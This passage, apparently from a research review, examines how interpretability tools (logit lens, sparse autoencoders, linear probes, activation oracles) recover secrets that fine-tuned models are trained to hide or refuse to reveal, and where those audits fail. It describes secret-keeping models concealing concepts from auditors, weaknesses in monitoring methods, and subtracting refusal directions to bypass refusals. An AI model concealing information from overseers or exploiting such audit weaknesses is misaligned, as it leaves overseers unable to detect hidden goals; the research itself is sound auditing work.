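The claim that more capable models leak more has weaker support. Fairoze and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.81 between a model's rating on a public leaderboard and the variety of digits in its output. Digit variety is only a proxy for leakage, and the correlation rests on eight models. It loses statistical significance if either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is removed, and the researchers call it only suggestive. They also found that one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, leaked more after its later stages of training than before them, but one model's training history cannot establish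 a rule about capability.

A model can reveal a secret number by avoiding it in a list, but a further experiment suggests that replies also leak secrets in other ways. The researchers took 178 prompts written by real users, gave six of the models a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that used only the general meaning and style of the remaining text identified the secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, reply length was the best clue. At least one such decoder beat chance for each of the six models. The test had only 80 cases, so the percentages are rough.

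They also tried facts about a user instead of digits. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages with some of a user's personal details in its context, and a classifier judged from each message whether a given detail had been in the context. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the details that were present. A language model that looked for explicit mentions detected 8%. In one case, the classifier correctly inferred from an email about productivity at work that the context included the user's reading about adoption, which the email never mentioned. The advantage is modest and comes from a single user profile, but a personal detail is closer to a hidden concept than a random number is.

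These results may not carry over to Taboo models, because the secret in these experiments was in the prompt, whereas a Taboo word is in the weights, and because the decoders needed many examples from the model under attack. Still, Bersia and Gaintseva trained their 20 subjects separately, so the moon subjects may well refuse in slightly different words from the leaf subjects. An activation reader trained on those refusals could learn the difference in wording and appear to have found the concept.

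Training a classifier only on the text of the refusals would test whether this happens. If the classifier could distinguish the moon subjects from the leaf subjects, the text could explain a probe's success on the same refusals without any hidden concept. Under the fixed-text condition, the classifier must fail because every subject has the same replies. The supplied answers therefore remove differences in length and style as well as the clue words.

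## Turning activations into words and features with the model's own parts

Researchers must turn recorded activations, which are lists of several thousand numbers, into a guess about the hidden concept. An activation oracle does this by answering questions, but its answers may reflect patterns learned in training rather than the activations. Simpler methods use either the vectors with which the subject model scores words or a catalogue of features already extracted from the original model. These methods only rank entries on a fixed list, so they cannot produce an invented explanation, but they can rank the wrong entry first.

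### The logit lens

A language model normally applies its output layer once, after its last layer. The logit lens applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, in four steps:

1. Take the vector h at one layer and one token.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector as the output layer expects.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W, which holds the vector u(w) for every token w. This gives one score per token.
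4. Rank the tokens by score, or turn the scores into probabilities.

In symbols, with softmax as the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on making such tools usable by non-experts, explains that the result is roughly what the model would write next if it had to produce its output at that layer. Early layers often give shallow or unrelated words, and later layers converge on the word the model writes.

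The method works because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a middle layer may already store "moon" along the direction that the output layer uses, though this isn't guaranteed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls this the assumption behind the lens and cites evidence that readings favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The Jacobian lens, a generalisation of the method, instead estimates how the activation would affect the output.

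The lens also returns only tokens, which do not correspond neatly to concepts. Qwen3-8B, for example, has separate tokens for "moon" with and without a leading space. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants. Concepts that span several tokens are harder to handle. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that a lens may return only "black" when the activation carries "black hole", and proposes a method for assembling whole phrases. In a test on ordinary words that the researchers had split into two tokens, the method ranked the original word first at least 98% of the time.

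### A word that peaks and is never written

In the first Taboo paper, Cywiński and colleagues applied the lens at every layer while a model whose secret word was "smile" wrote a hint. The model never wrote "smile", but the word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37 of 42. The peaks tended to come at small tokens such as "a", "the" or an apostrophe. The paper cites research suggesting that such tokens carry a lot of information about the context. A simpler possibility is that a noun often follows "a" or "the", so "smile" is a natural candidate for the next word until the last layers suppress it.

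They turned this observation into an automatic method that averages each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, discards every token the model wrote, and returns the most probable of the rest. The top token was the secret word for 16.5% of replies, and the top five included it for 35%. With ten replies from each model, the top five included the word at least once for 75% of the models.

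That is well above chance, but another language model did better just by reading the hints. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret couldn't choose a layer that way.

### Subtracting what the replies share

A raw reading mostly reflects things unrelated to the secret. In the follow-up paper, Cywiński and colleagues list the top 100 tokens for a model whose secret is "gold", just after a user has asked it for a clue. "Gold" is first, and its translations appear throughout. But the second and third entries are versions of "sorry", and "I", "Unfortunately" and "Okay" are in the top 25. These are ways to begin a reply, which makes sense because the activations come from the markers that open the assistant's turn.

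Other tools have the same problem. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that looks up which stored activations most resemble the one under study. The agent's instructions for finding a secret word require it to exclude filler words, because punctuation and filler would otherwise usually be the top matches.

Bersia and Gaintseva remove the shared part by subtraction. They run the subject and the original model on the same prompts, average the layer-18 activations of each, and take the difference:

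δ = mean h₁₈(subject) − mean h₁₈(original)

They then apply the output layer to δ and look up the rank of the secret word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I" scores 20 on both the subject's average activation and the original model's, while "moon" scores 9 on the subject's and 3 on the original's. On the subject's activation alone, "I" ranks above "moon". Scores are sums of products, so if we ignore normalisation, each word's score on δ is the difference between its two scores. That gives 0 for "I" and 6 for "moon", so "moon" ranks higher on δ.

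The table gives the rank of "moon" among 151,936 tokens for the two moon subjects trained on Taboo data alone. A lower number is better. When Bersia and Gaintseva shuffled the labels, the typical rank was about 78,000, close to the middle of the vocabulary.

| Moon subject | Hint | Refusal | Silent thought | Fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 6 | 15 | 7 | 2,486 |
| Strict | 18 | about 58,000 | 41 | 7,277 |

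The best ranks are less informative than they look, because the original model has no secret word and writes about something else when a user asks it for a hint. The difference δ therefore includes everything that separates a reply about the moon from a reply about another subject, and "moon" would probably rank high even if the lens only picked up the text of the hints. This also applies to the cooperative subject's rank of 15 in the refusal condition, where it mostly keeps giving hints.

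Only the fixed-text condition compares the two models on identical words. In that condition, "moon" is in the top 2% of the vocabulary for the cooperative subject and the top 5% for the strict one. If these ranks are typical, fine-tuning has moved the activations towards "moon" even where no reply mentions it. But an auditor who reads the top 100 tokens would not see the word at these ranks, so the method could help only to check an existing suspicion about "moon".

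The strict subject's rank of about 58,000 during refusals should not be read as meaningful, even though it is better than the middle of the list. The ranks for the other four strict subjects trained on Taboo data alone fall on both sides of chance, from about 38,600 for "book" to 141,600 for "leaf". The ranks also depend on the choice of token. Without the leading space, the strict subject's rank for "moon" worsens to about 96,500 in refusals, and the cooperative subject's rank under hints worsens from 6 to 25.

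The word "leaf" ranks near the bottom of the vocabulary during refusals for both strict leaf subjects, including the one trained partly on ordinary chat. Something about those refusals seems to lower its score relative to other words, but Bersia and Gaintseva do not discuss why.

### When the lens misses a concept

The lens can fail badly. For the cooperative subject trained on Taboo data alone, it ranks "book" only 965th under hints, although the base oracle names the word in 92% of graded answers. An oracle might get the word from the text of the hints, so the gap could reflect a difference in how well the lens and the oracle recover text.

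The fixed-text condition rules that out, because "book" ranks about 97,700 there, worse than with shuffled labels, yet the oracle names it in 96% of graded answers. When the oracle received activations from the strict book subject over the same neutral sentences, none of its graded answers named the word, so it isn't simply biased toward answering "book".

So the cooperative subject's activations contained enough information to identify "book", but the lens did not detect it. The lens only tests whether an activation points in the direction that would make the model write "book". The subject may store the concept in another direction, which later layers would translate into words if needed. *PatchLens* warns more generally that information a model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

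A good rank on identical text is therefore decent evidence that a concept is present, but a bad rank is very weak evidence that it is absent. The subtraction averages over many prompts, so it keeps what is constant across them and loses any secret that changes between prompts, such as the encoded side instructions. It also requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Comparing activations with the vectors for input words

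A close relative of the logit lens skips the output layer. A model also has an embedding e(w) for each token, the vector it starts from when it reads that token. The follow-up paper ranks tokens by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity(w) = h · e(w) / (length of h × length of e(w))

Cywiński and colleagues hoped this would reveal the words a model is processing at a token, rather than the words it is about to write. The two methods gave similar lists for their Taboo models, which is unsurprising because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for reading and writing tokens.

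The difference matters more for the side-instruction model, which is based on Llama 3.3 70B and has separate matrices. Embedding similarity shows this model decoding the instruction word by word as it reads a Base64 string. For example, "demonstrate" shows up strongly at the piece "GU", which completes the Base64 code for that word. The logit lens was much less useful on the Base64 string, presumably because the next piece in the middle of the string is more Base64.

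### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods are limited to directions that stand for tokens. A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions. Researchers train it on a large number of activations to rebuild each one from a few entries in a long list of features:

h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each v is a feature's direction, and each a measures how active that feature is at this token. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes most of the a's to zero, so each activation uses only a few features. The idea comes from older work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

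Many features have a recognisable meaning. In the first Taboo paper, Cywiński and colleagues used a public autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the original Gemma. Feature 9936, which corresponds to "smile", was strongly active at several tokens of a reply in which the "smile" model never wrote the word.

The most active features are often too general to be useful, for instance those that respond to punctuation. The follow-up paper therefore scores each feature by combining its activity with its rarity:

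score(f) = (mean activation of f over the selected tokens) × log(1 / d)

Here d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. Suppose a "gold" feature has activations of 12 and 8 on two selected tokens, so its mean is 10, and it is active on one token in 1,000 in ordinary text. Its score is 10 × log(1,000), or about 69. A punctuation feature with a mean of 30 that is active on half of all tokens scores 30 × log(2), or about 21. The "gold" feature ranks first although its mean activation is only a third as large. Search engines use a similar formula to stop common words from dominating their results.

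To work out what a feature means, the researchers either use a short description written by a language model or list the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the feature's direction. For the "gold" model, one of the top features has the description "references to valuable materials, particularly gold", and its nearest tokens are spellings of "gold". The top feature overall is about artificial intelligence.

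An autoencoder can only find concepts it has learned features for, so one trained on the original model may miss concepts that fine-tuning added. Barez and colleagues also note that features can split, merge or change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

This method had some help in the first Taboo paper, because the researchers picked the features that matched each secret word by hand, which requires knowing the words. Even so, the most active feature was correct for only 12% of replies, and the top five included the correct one for 35%.

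### Giving the readings to an auditor

To turn a list of 100 tokens into a guess, Cywiński and colleagues in the follow-up paper gave the readings to their auditor model, along with the user's prompt and the subject's reply. They compared the auditor's success with and without the readings, first on the standard prompts and then on the direct ones, in which the user demands the secret.

They chose which tokens to read separately for each family. They read the markers that open the assistant's turn for Taboo models, the first-person pronouns in the user's message for gender models, and the encoded string for the side instruction. All of these tokens come before the reply, so the reply cannot have affected the readings.

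The first table shows results on standard prompts. The taboo and gender figures are percentages of correct guesses, and the side-instruction figures are similarity scores out of 100. The numbers in parentheses are from the control, in which the readings came from the original model.

| What the auditor received | Taboo word | User's gender | Side instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42 | 52 | 24 |
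| Plus logit lens tokens | 84 (19) | 68 (52) | 19 (13) |
| Plus embedding-similarity tokens | 85 (30) | 56 (49) | 49 (27) |
| Plus feature descriptions | 62 (19) | 85 (50) | 20 (6) |
| Plus tokens nearest to the features | 85 (9) | 58 (42) | 35 (14) |

The Taboo result is strong because the right readings double the auditor's success and cannot be copied from the hints, since the model had not written any when the readings were taken. The 84% measures the logit lens and the auditor together, because the auditor can use the hint to narrow the list, for example by looking for a metal and ignoring "Sorry".

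In the control, which uses readings from the original model, the auditor's success on Taboo falls from 42% to between 9% and 30%. The auditor is told that the top tokens often include the secret word, so it apparently relies on the list over a good hint. In a real audit nobody knows whether there is a secret, and an auditor like this one could easily report a false one.

Cywiński and colleagues conclude that words help more than feature descriptions in all three families, but their results support this for only two. The last two rows of the table compare sparse-autoencoder features presented as tokens and as descriptions, and tokens score higher for Taboo (85 against 62) and for the side instruction (35 against 20). The researchers' explanation is convincing for these two families, where the secret is a particular word or phrase and a description such as one about "shades of orange and gold"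 is too broad to identify it.

For the user's gender, however, descriptions score higher, 85 to 58. The auditor only has to choose between two options, so a broad description is enough. The word lists are also confusing because they tend to contain words for both genders. For the male model, embedding similarity often ranked words about women above words about men. The descriptions also had an advantage over the logit lens because the auditor first filtered the features for relevance to gender, but not the lens tokens.

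### Why refusals gave little to read

On direct prompts, the subject usually refuses. The results for two of the families hardly suffer, while those for Taboo collapse.

| What the auditor received | Taboo word | User's gender | Side instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1 | 50 | 13 |
| Plus logit lens tokens | 4 | 66 | 21 |
| Plus embedding-similarity tokens | 3 | 58 | 52 |
| Plus feature descriptions | 1 | 87 | 26 |
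| Plus tokens nearest to the features | 3 | 61 | 42 |

The best black-box prompting methods, which use no activations, beat all of these readings on gender and the side instruction. No method in this comparison reached 8% on the Taboo word, but a prompting variant the researchers tested separately did far better.

Cywiński and colleagues attribute the collapse to a model's ability to refuse without retrieving its secret word. The other two families fit this account. Whatever the models answer, a gender model still processes the word "my" in a question about the user's gender, and the side-instruction model still processes the encoded string. The Taboo prompts contain nothing comparable that would make the model retrieve the word.

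The collapse also suggests that, in these models, reading "gold" on standard prompts depends on the user having asked for a hint. If fine-tuning had left a constant trace of "gold" at the markers that open the assistant's turn, the word should appear there under both kinds of prompt, and it mostly does not. However, when the model is about to refuse, words like "Sorry" may push "gold" out of the top 100 even if the trace is there.

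Bersia and Gaintseva's ranks agree with this explanation. Their cooperative and strict "moon" subjects received the same demands for the secret. The lens ranked "moon" 15 for the cooperative subject, which kept hinting, and about 58,000 for the strict one, which refused. But the lens also ranked "book" near 97,700 even though an oracle could read it almost every time. The lens alone therefore cannot show that a refusing model has not retrieved its word.

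## Training a linear probe and judging what its accuracy shows

Researchers train a linear probe on activations labelled with the right answers, and it learns whichever directions best separate the labels. Unlike the logit lens, it can use directions that don't stand for words. Probes therefore succeed much more often than the lens, but it is harder to tell what information a successful probe is using.

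### From activations to a guess

Bersia and Gaintseva trained a separate probe for each prompting condition at each of three layers (9, 18 and 27 of 36). The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the activations over all the tokens of a reply, so that each recording becomes one vector v of 4,096 numbers.
2. Standardise each of these numbers by subtracting its mean across recordings and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops the numbers with the widest range from dominating.
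3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns the standardised vector z into a probability for each label.
4. Test the probe on recordings left out of the fitting.

The model in step 3 is:

score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c)

probability(c) = exp(score(c)) / (sum of exp(score(k)) over all labels k)

The six labels are the five secret words and "base", which stands for the original Qwen3-8B. Each label c has a learned vector w(c) and constant b(c). Fitting adjusts these values to make the right labels probable, with a penalty on large weights. A language model's output layer works similarly but has a vector for every token in the vocabulary.

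All four moon subjects share the label "moon". Each probe has about 2,100 examples, with about 100 recordings from each of the 20 subjects and 100 from the original model. The researchers split these into five parts, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Condition | Layer 9 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
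|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Refusal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Silent thought | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Fixed text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Off-topic | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

Guessing at random among six labels would give 16.7%. Even the worst probe, at 98.3%, made only about 35 mistakes in 2,100.

### Recognising the model instead of the concept

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, which is one reason to distrust its accuracy on those examples. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, demonstrated this with 48 prompts, half of them on topics politically sensitive in China. A probe on Qwen3-8B fit the true labels perfectly, but it also fit randomly shuffled labels perfectly. The difference appeared only on prompts left out of the fitting, where accuracy was about 50%, or chance, with shuffled labels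 and 73% to 100% across eight models with the true labels.

Bersia and Gaintseva also tested their probe on recordings left out of the fitting, so this problem can't explain their result. However, they split the recordings at random, using about 80 of each subject's 100 recordings for fitting and the other 20 for testing. They therefore never tested the probe on a model that was left out of the fitting, as they acknowledge.

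To see why this matters, suppose that fine-tuning shifts all of a model's activations by some vector s, for reasons that have nothing to do with its secret word. The four moon subjects have shifts s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. In 4,096 dimensions, 20 random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the probe could simply set

w(moon) = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

This gives a high score to every recording from a moon subject and a score near zero to the others, so the probe would be almost perfect without detecting anything about the moon.

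Zolfaghari (2026) found such shifts in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, a study of models fine-tuned to give right or wrong answers. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty, then trained a probe to tell the two copies apart. The probe distinguished them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five models tested. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

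The results in Bersia and Gaintseva's table fit this explanation. Accuracy is highest when every subject has the same neutral replies, perhaps because the text then has less variation to obscure each model's shift. If the probe depended on the subject using its word, one would expect accuracy to be highest with hints. The differences are tiny, so this is weak evidence.

A better control for this problem gives all of a subject's recordings the same randomly chosen label. If a probe can still reach 99% when "moon" stands for an arbitrary group of four subjects, the original 99% is not evidence that the probe detects the concept of the moon. The usual control, which gives each recording its own random label, would not expose the problem. The 100 recordings from one subject would no longer share a label, so recognising the subject wouldn't help and accuracy would fall to chance.

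### Holding out whole models

A better split puts all of a subject's recordings in either the training set or the test set. With Bersia and Gaintseva's 20 subjects, researchers could do this in four rounds. In the first, they would set aside the five cooperative subjects trained only on Taboo data, one for each word. They would fit the probe on about 1,500 recordings from the other 15 subjects and test it on the roughly 500 from the five set aside. The other rounds would set aside the cooperative subjects trained on mixed data, then each of the two kinds of strict subject. Researchers would have to drop the label "base" because there is only one original model, leaving five labels and raising chance accuracy to 20%.

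A probe that has only memorised 15 shifts should do badly on the new subjects, which have different shifts, while one that has learned a direction common to all moon subjects should still work.

This split also gives a more realistic sample size. A probe that misclassifies one recording from a new subject will probably misclassify most of the others, so the test has closer to 20 independent cases than 2,000. If the probe classified 16 of the 20 subjects correctly, its accuracy would be 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That would still be impressive, because random guessing would get all five subjects in a round right only once in 3,125 tries.

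*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) measured how much a stricter split can lower accuracy, using 36 fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model. Two copies were trained on each of 18 datasets, which covered five domains, such as medicine and code. Rane recorded the copies' activations on 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."

When the classifier was trained on one of a dataset's two runs, it identified the dataset from the other run 100% of the time. When Rane held out both runs and had the classifier predict only the domain, accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 20% by chance. A label shuffle showed that the classifier in an earlier pilot had scored perfectly on domain only by recognising datasets it had already seen.

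The contrast with the 61% shows that a classifier can get a perfect score and still be much worse at recognising what the models have in common. The 61% doesn't predict how well a probe would do on Taboo models, though. Rane's classifier used only 78 summary numbers per model, mostly about the size and spread of the activations, and a full probe might do better. With 18 datasets, the uncertainty is also large, from about 42% to 81%.

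### How far the transfer test answers the objection

Bersia and Gaintseva ran a further test that partly addresses this. They divided the recordings into 16 groups by subject type (cooperative or strict), training data (pure or mixed) and condition (hint, refusal, silent thought or fixed text). Each group contains five subjects, one per word. They trained a probe on one group, tested it on all the others, and repeated this at layers 4, 8, 18 and 33.

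Bersia and Gaintseva present testing the probe on other groups as a check that it works across prompts and training protocols, but most of these tests are also on new models. For any training group, three of the other 15 groups contain the same five models under different prompts, and the remaining 12 contain models the probe was not trained on. They report strong transfer between groups, which is hard to explain if the probe only memorised a separate shift for each model.

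The simplest form of the objection therefore probably fails, but the four moon subjects are still not independent of each other. The strict and cooperative subjects share their hint conversations, and all the subjects used the same random seed. A probe may therefore detect traces of a particular set of conversations, including accidental habits of wording. Rane's easy test has the same weakness, since it measures whether a classifier can recognise a second model trained on familiar data. When Rane drew new examples from the same datasets, the classifier still identified the dataset 98% of the time.

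A harder test would be to train new subjects for "moon" on hints that a different model wrote independently, then apply the old probe. If the probe still predicted "moon", the shared training conversations could not explain that prediction.

Some of the transfer may also come from clue words. Two cooperative subjects with the concept "moon" write about orbits and night skies when a user asks for a hint, so a probe trained on one set of hints could work on the other by detecting those words. Transfer to strict subjects under the fixed-text condition is much better evidence, because those replies contain no clues. An average over all pairs of groups would combine these two kinds of transfer.

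The transfer test leaves out the off-topic condition, so the 98.3% to 99.7% accuracy in that condition still comes from the random split. Interpreting probe accuracy takes the same care when researchers put probes inside an activation oracle or use them as lie detectors.

### Predicting answers that a model refuses to give

Another way to avoid the problem is to vary the concept within a single model. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) did this with the chat models Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B-Chat. They tested whether information that a model refuses to give is still present in its activations.

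The researchers gave each model sentences of the form "This document describes [entity]", where the entity was one of 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders or 1,000 invented people. They recorded the activation at the last token. The sentence contains no request, so the model has nothing to refuse. The researchers separately obtained each model's answers to questions it often refuses, such as the average IQ of people in a country or the share of an occupation with a criminal record. These questions need not have true answers, because the aim is to predict the model's answers.

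These answers are numbers, so the probe is a regression instead of a classifier. It predicts the answer as a weighted sum of the activation, with weights

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Here each row of A is the activation for one entity, y lists the model's answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The researchers tested the probe on entities not used to fit it and measured the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual answers, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

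For occupations, the correlations for Gemma 2 9B were around 0.7 on most questions, and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. Correlations were highest on average for countries, where they exceeded 0.8 for average IQ. They were much weaker for political leaders and invented people, which is unsurprising for invented people because there are no facts about them for a model to learn.

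A model's fingerprint cannot produce these correlations, because all the activations for a given probe come from the same model. But the correlations are somewhat inflated, since Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each question. Some of the predicted answers were also never hidden, because the models didn't refuse everything. Gemma 2 9B, for example, refused every question about substance abuse in an occupation but none about yearly income.

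The probe may also be detecting something other than the belief it was trained to predict. An activation for "surgeons" probably carries information about education and income, and a model asked for the average IQ of surgeons may work out a number from those. A probe that detects education would then predict the answer well, even if the model stores no IQ for surgeons. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of probes, which can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the target.

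### Whether a probe survives further training

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the activations and answers of the three models' base versions, which have not learned to refuse. They then applied each probe unchanged to the corresponding chat model's activations. For many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the chat model's answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They often failed on questions about political leaders and invented people, but probes trained on the chat model often did poorly on those too.

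This is good evidence that, for some topics, training a model to refuse leaves the underlying information in the same place, so an auditor could train a probe on a model that answers freely and apply it to one that doesn't. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning models made by distillation (training on another model's outputs). It reports that probes can still work on the distilled model even though the relevant direction has moved.

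But this doesn't always work. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained probes on original models to tell true statements from false ones, using facts unrelated to the rest of the experiment. They then tested how well the probes separated real things from fictional ones, using statements that some person or thing exists. They ran this test on the original models and on copies fine-tuned on synthetic documents, following the AuditBench recipe for hidden behaviours. After fine-tuning, the probe's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama 3.3 70B.

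A drop like this has more than one possible cause, so failed transfer is less informative than successful transfer. The documents described invented companies and people as real, and the fine-tuned models became more likely to treat other fictions as real, so the information may have changed as well as its location. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found that padding a prompt to a different length can be enough to make a probe fail.

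### Controls for the text and the original model

Random labels and held-out models test how well a probe generalises. To test whether it needs activations at all, researchers can train a second classifier on the text alone. Rane trained one on the replies to the neutral prompts, and it identified the domain 64% of the time, slightly more often than the probe trained on activations (61%). The activations may still contain information that the text doesn't, but these results provide no evidence that they do.

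Averaging makes this control especially important. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3 8B to detect whether a short passage involved ambition. A probe on the average of the input vectors, before any of the model's layers had processed them, was right 87% of the time, even though that average only records which words occur. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes also average over the reply, so a probe on hints about the moon might succeed using little more than which words the hints contain.

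Other checks take less work. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, and with probes that point in random directions.

Probing the original model shows how much of the result existed before fine-tuning. In Zolfaghari's study, the probes that separated right from wrong answers had an AUC near 1 on the fine-tuned models. The best AUC on the original models was already between 0.73 and 0.84, so fine-tuning can account only for the increase above that.

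Bersia and Gaintseva included the original Qwen3-8B only as a sixth label, which the probe always classified correctly. A more useful control would be to run the original model on the moon subject's hints and apply a probe for the five words. The original model has no secret word, so if the probe still predicted "moon", the text of the hints would be enough to explain that prediction.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

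Even a probe that passes all these checks only shows that a concept is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The usual method is to remove the probe's direction while the model runs:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1. At α = 1, the new activation has no component along v. For the moon subject, researchers would remove the "moon" direction, ask for a hint, and check whether the reply still described the moon. Removing a random direction should not stop the reply from describing the moon. If the probe had only learned a fingerprint, removing its direction should leave the hints largely intact. Bersia and Gaintseva report no such test on their subjects.

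Frank used this method on four models that avoid politically sensitive topics. Subtracting the political direction led three of them to give accurate answers, while the fourth made up answers about the wrong historical events. As controls, Frank also subtracted directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction. However, on Qwen3-8B the refusals disappeared only at α = 8, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large instead of just removing it. This shows that the direction can change the model's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it.

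Large changes to a model's activations can also disrupt its output. Zolfaghari added the direction for wrong answers to models trained to give right ones. The effects were small and inconsistent, and larger additions often made the models repeat the same few words, so the experiment could not show whether the direction matters.

A null result from deleting a probe's direction is no easier to interpret, because a model may store the same information in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deleted a probe's direction and then trained a new probe on what was left. In one small model, probe accuracy was 100% both before and after the deletion. When the researchers removed the information more thoroughly, two pretrained models' accuracy on the task fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random removals of the same kind. Deleting only one direction had wrongly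 suggested that the models didn't need this information.

Shrivastava and Holtzman tried to show, without an intervention, that models use the information a probe finds. They had the models compare thousands of pairs, such as which of two occupations has the higher IQ, and turned the choices into a ranking. For both IQ and the share of women in an occupation, Gemma 2 9B's ranking correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7. They take this as evidence that the model actively uses the information. The correlation makes that more plausible, but general knowledge about occupations could produce both the probe's predictions and the model's choices.

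Probe accuracy alone does not show whether a model uses a concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activations that represent the objects changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from these parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. A probe's failure therefore does not prove that a concept plays no part in the model's computation.

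## Language models trained to describe activations

A language model trained to describe activations can answer in sentences and name concepts that nobody chose in advance. By comparison, researchers have to suspect a concept such as "moon" before they train a linear probe to detect it, and the logit lens returns only single tokens. However, the language model can also make things up, and readers can't tell an invented answer from a correct one by its wording.

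The idea of training a language model to read activations in this way comes from LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt published in 2024. They recorded activations from conversations where the assistant had instructions to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and trained a model to answer questions about those instructions. Activation oracles apply the same method with much broader training.

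### How an activation oracle works

An oracle starts as a copy of the subject's original model, plus a LoRA adapter. Karvonen and colleagues use it in four steps:

1. Run the subject model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, usually halfway through the model.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. The placeholder is a question mark, so with three activations the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the secret word in this text?"
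3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, after its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the remaining layers run, so that the oracle writes an answer.

The addition in step 3 follows this formula:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's vector at the placeholder, v is the subject's activation, and the bars stand for length. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes the added vector as long as h. The oracle can therefore take activations from any layer, or differences between two models' activations, without manual rescaling. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h with v instead of adding v to h, the vectors at the placeholders grew up to 100,000 times longer during training.

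The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an assistant's instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the words just before or just after the recorded ones |

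The third kind needs no labels because any text supplies the answers. All the training activations come from the original model, so an oracle that names a Taboo word is doing something it wasn't trained to do. Most of its training was in recovering or continuing nearby text, which is one reason to worry that it mainly reads the text.

### What the oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the three families of secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues, using prompts in which the user demands the secret. For Taboo, the user writes "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and the subject declines. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the encoded side instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle identified the user's gender about 97%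 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Taboo result is an improvement, but the oracle still fails four times out of five. The result also depends on which activations the oracle receives. A single activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked better for Taboo than activations from the whole prompt. For an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data, switching to the single activation raised the recovery rate from 4.4% to 21.6%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who doesn't know the answer would struggle to tune this choice.

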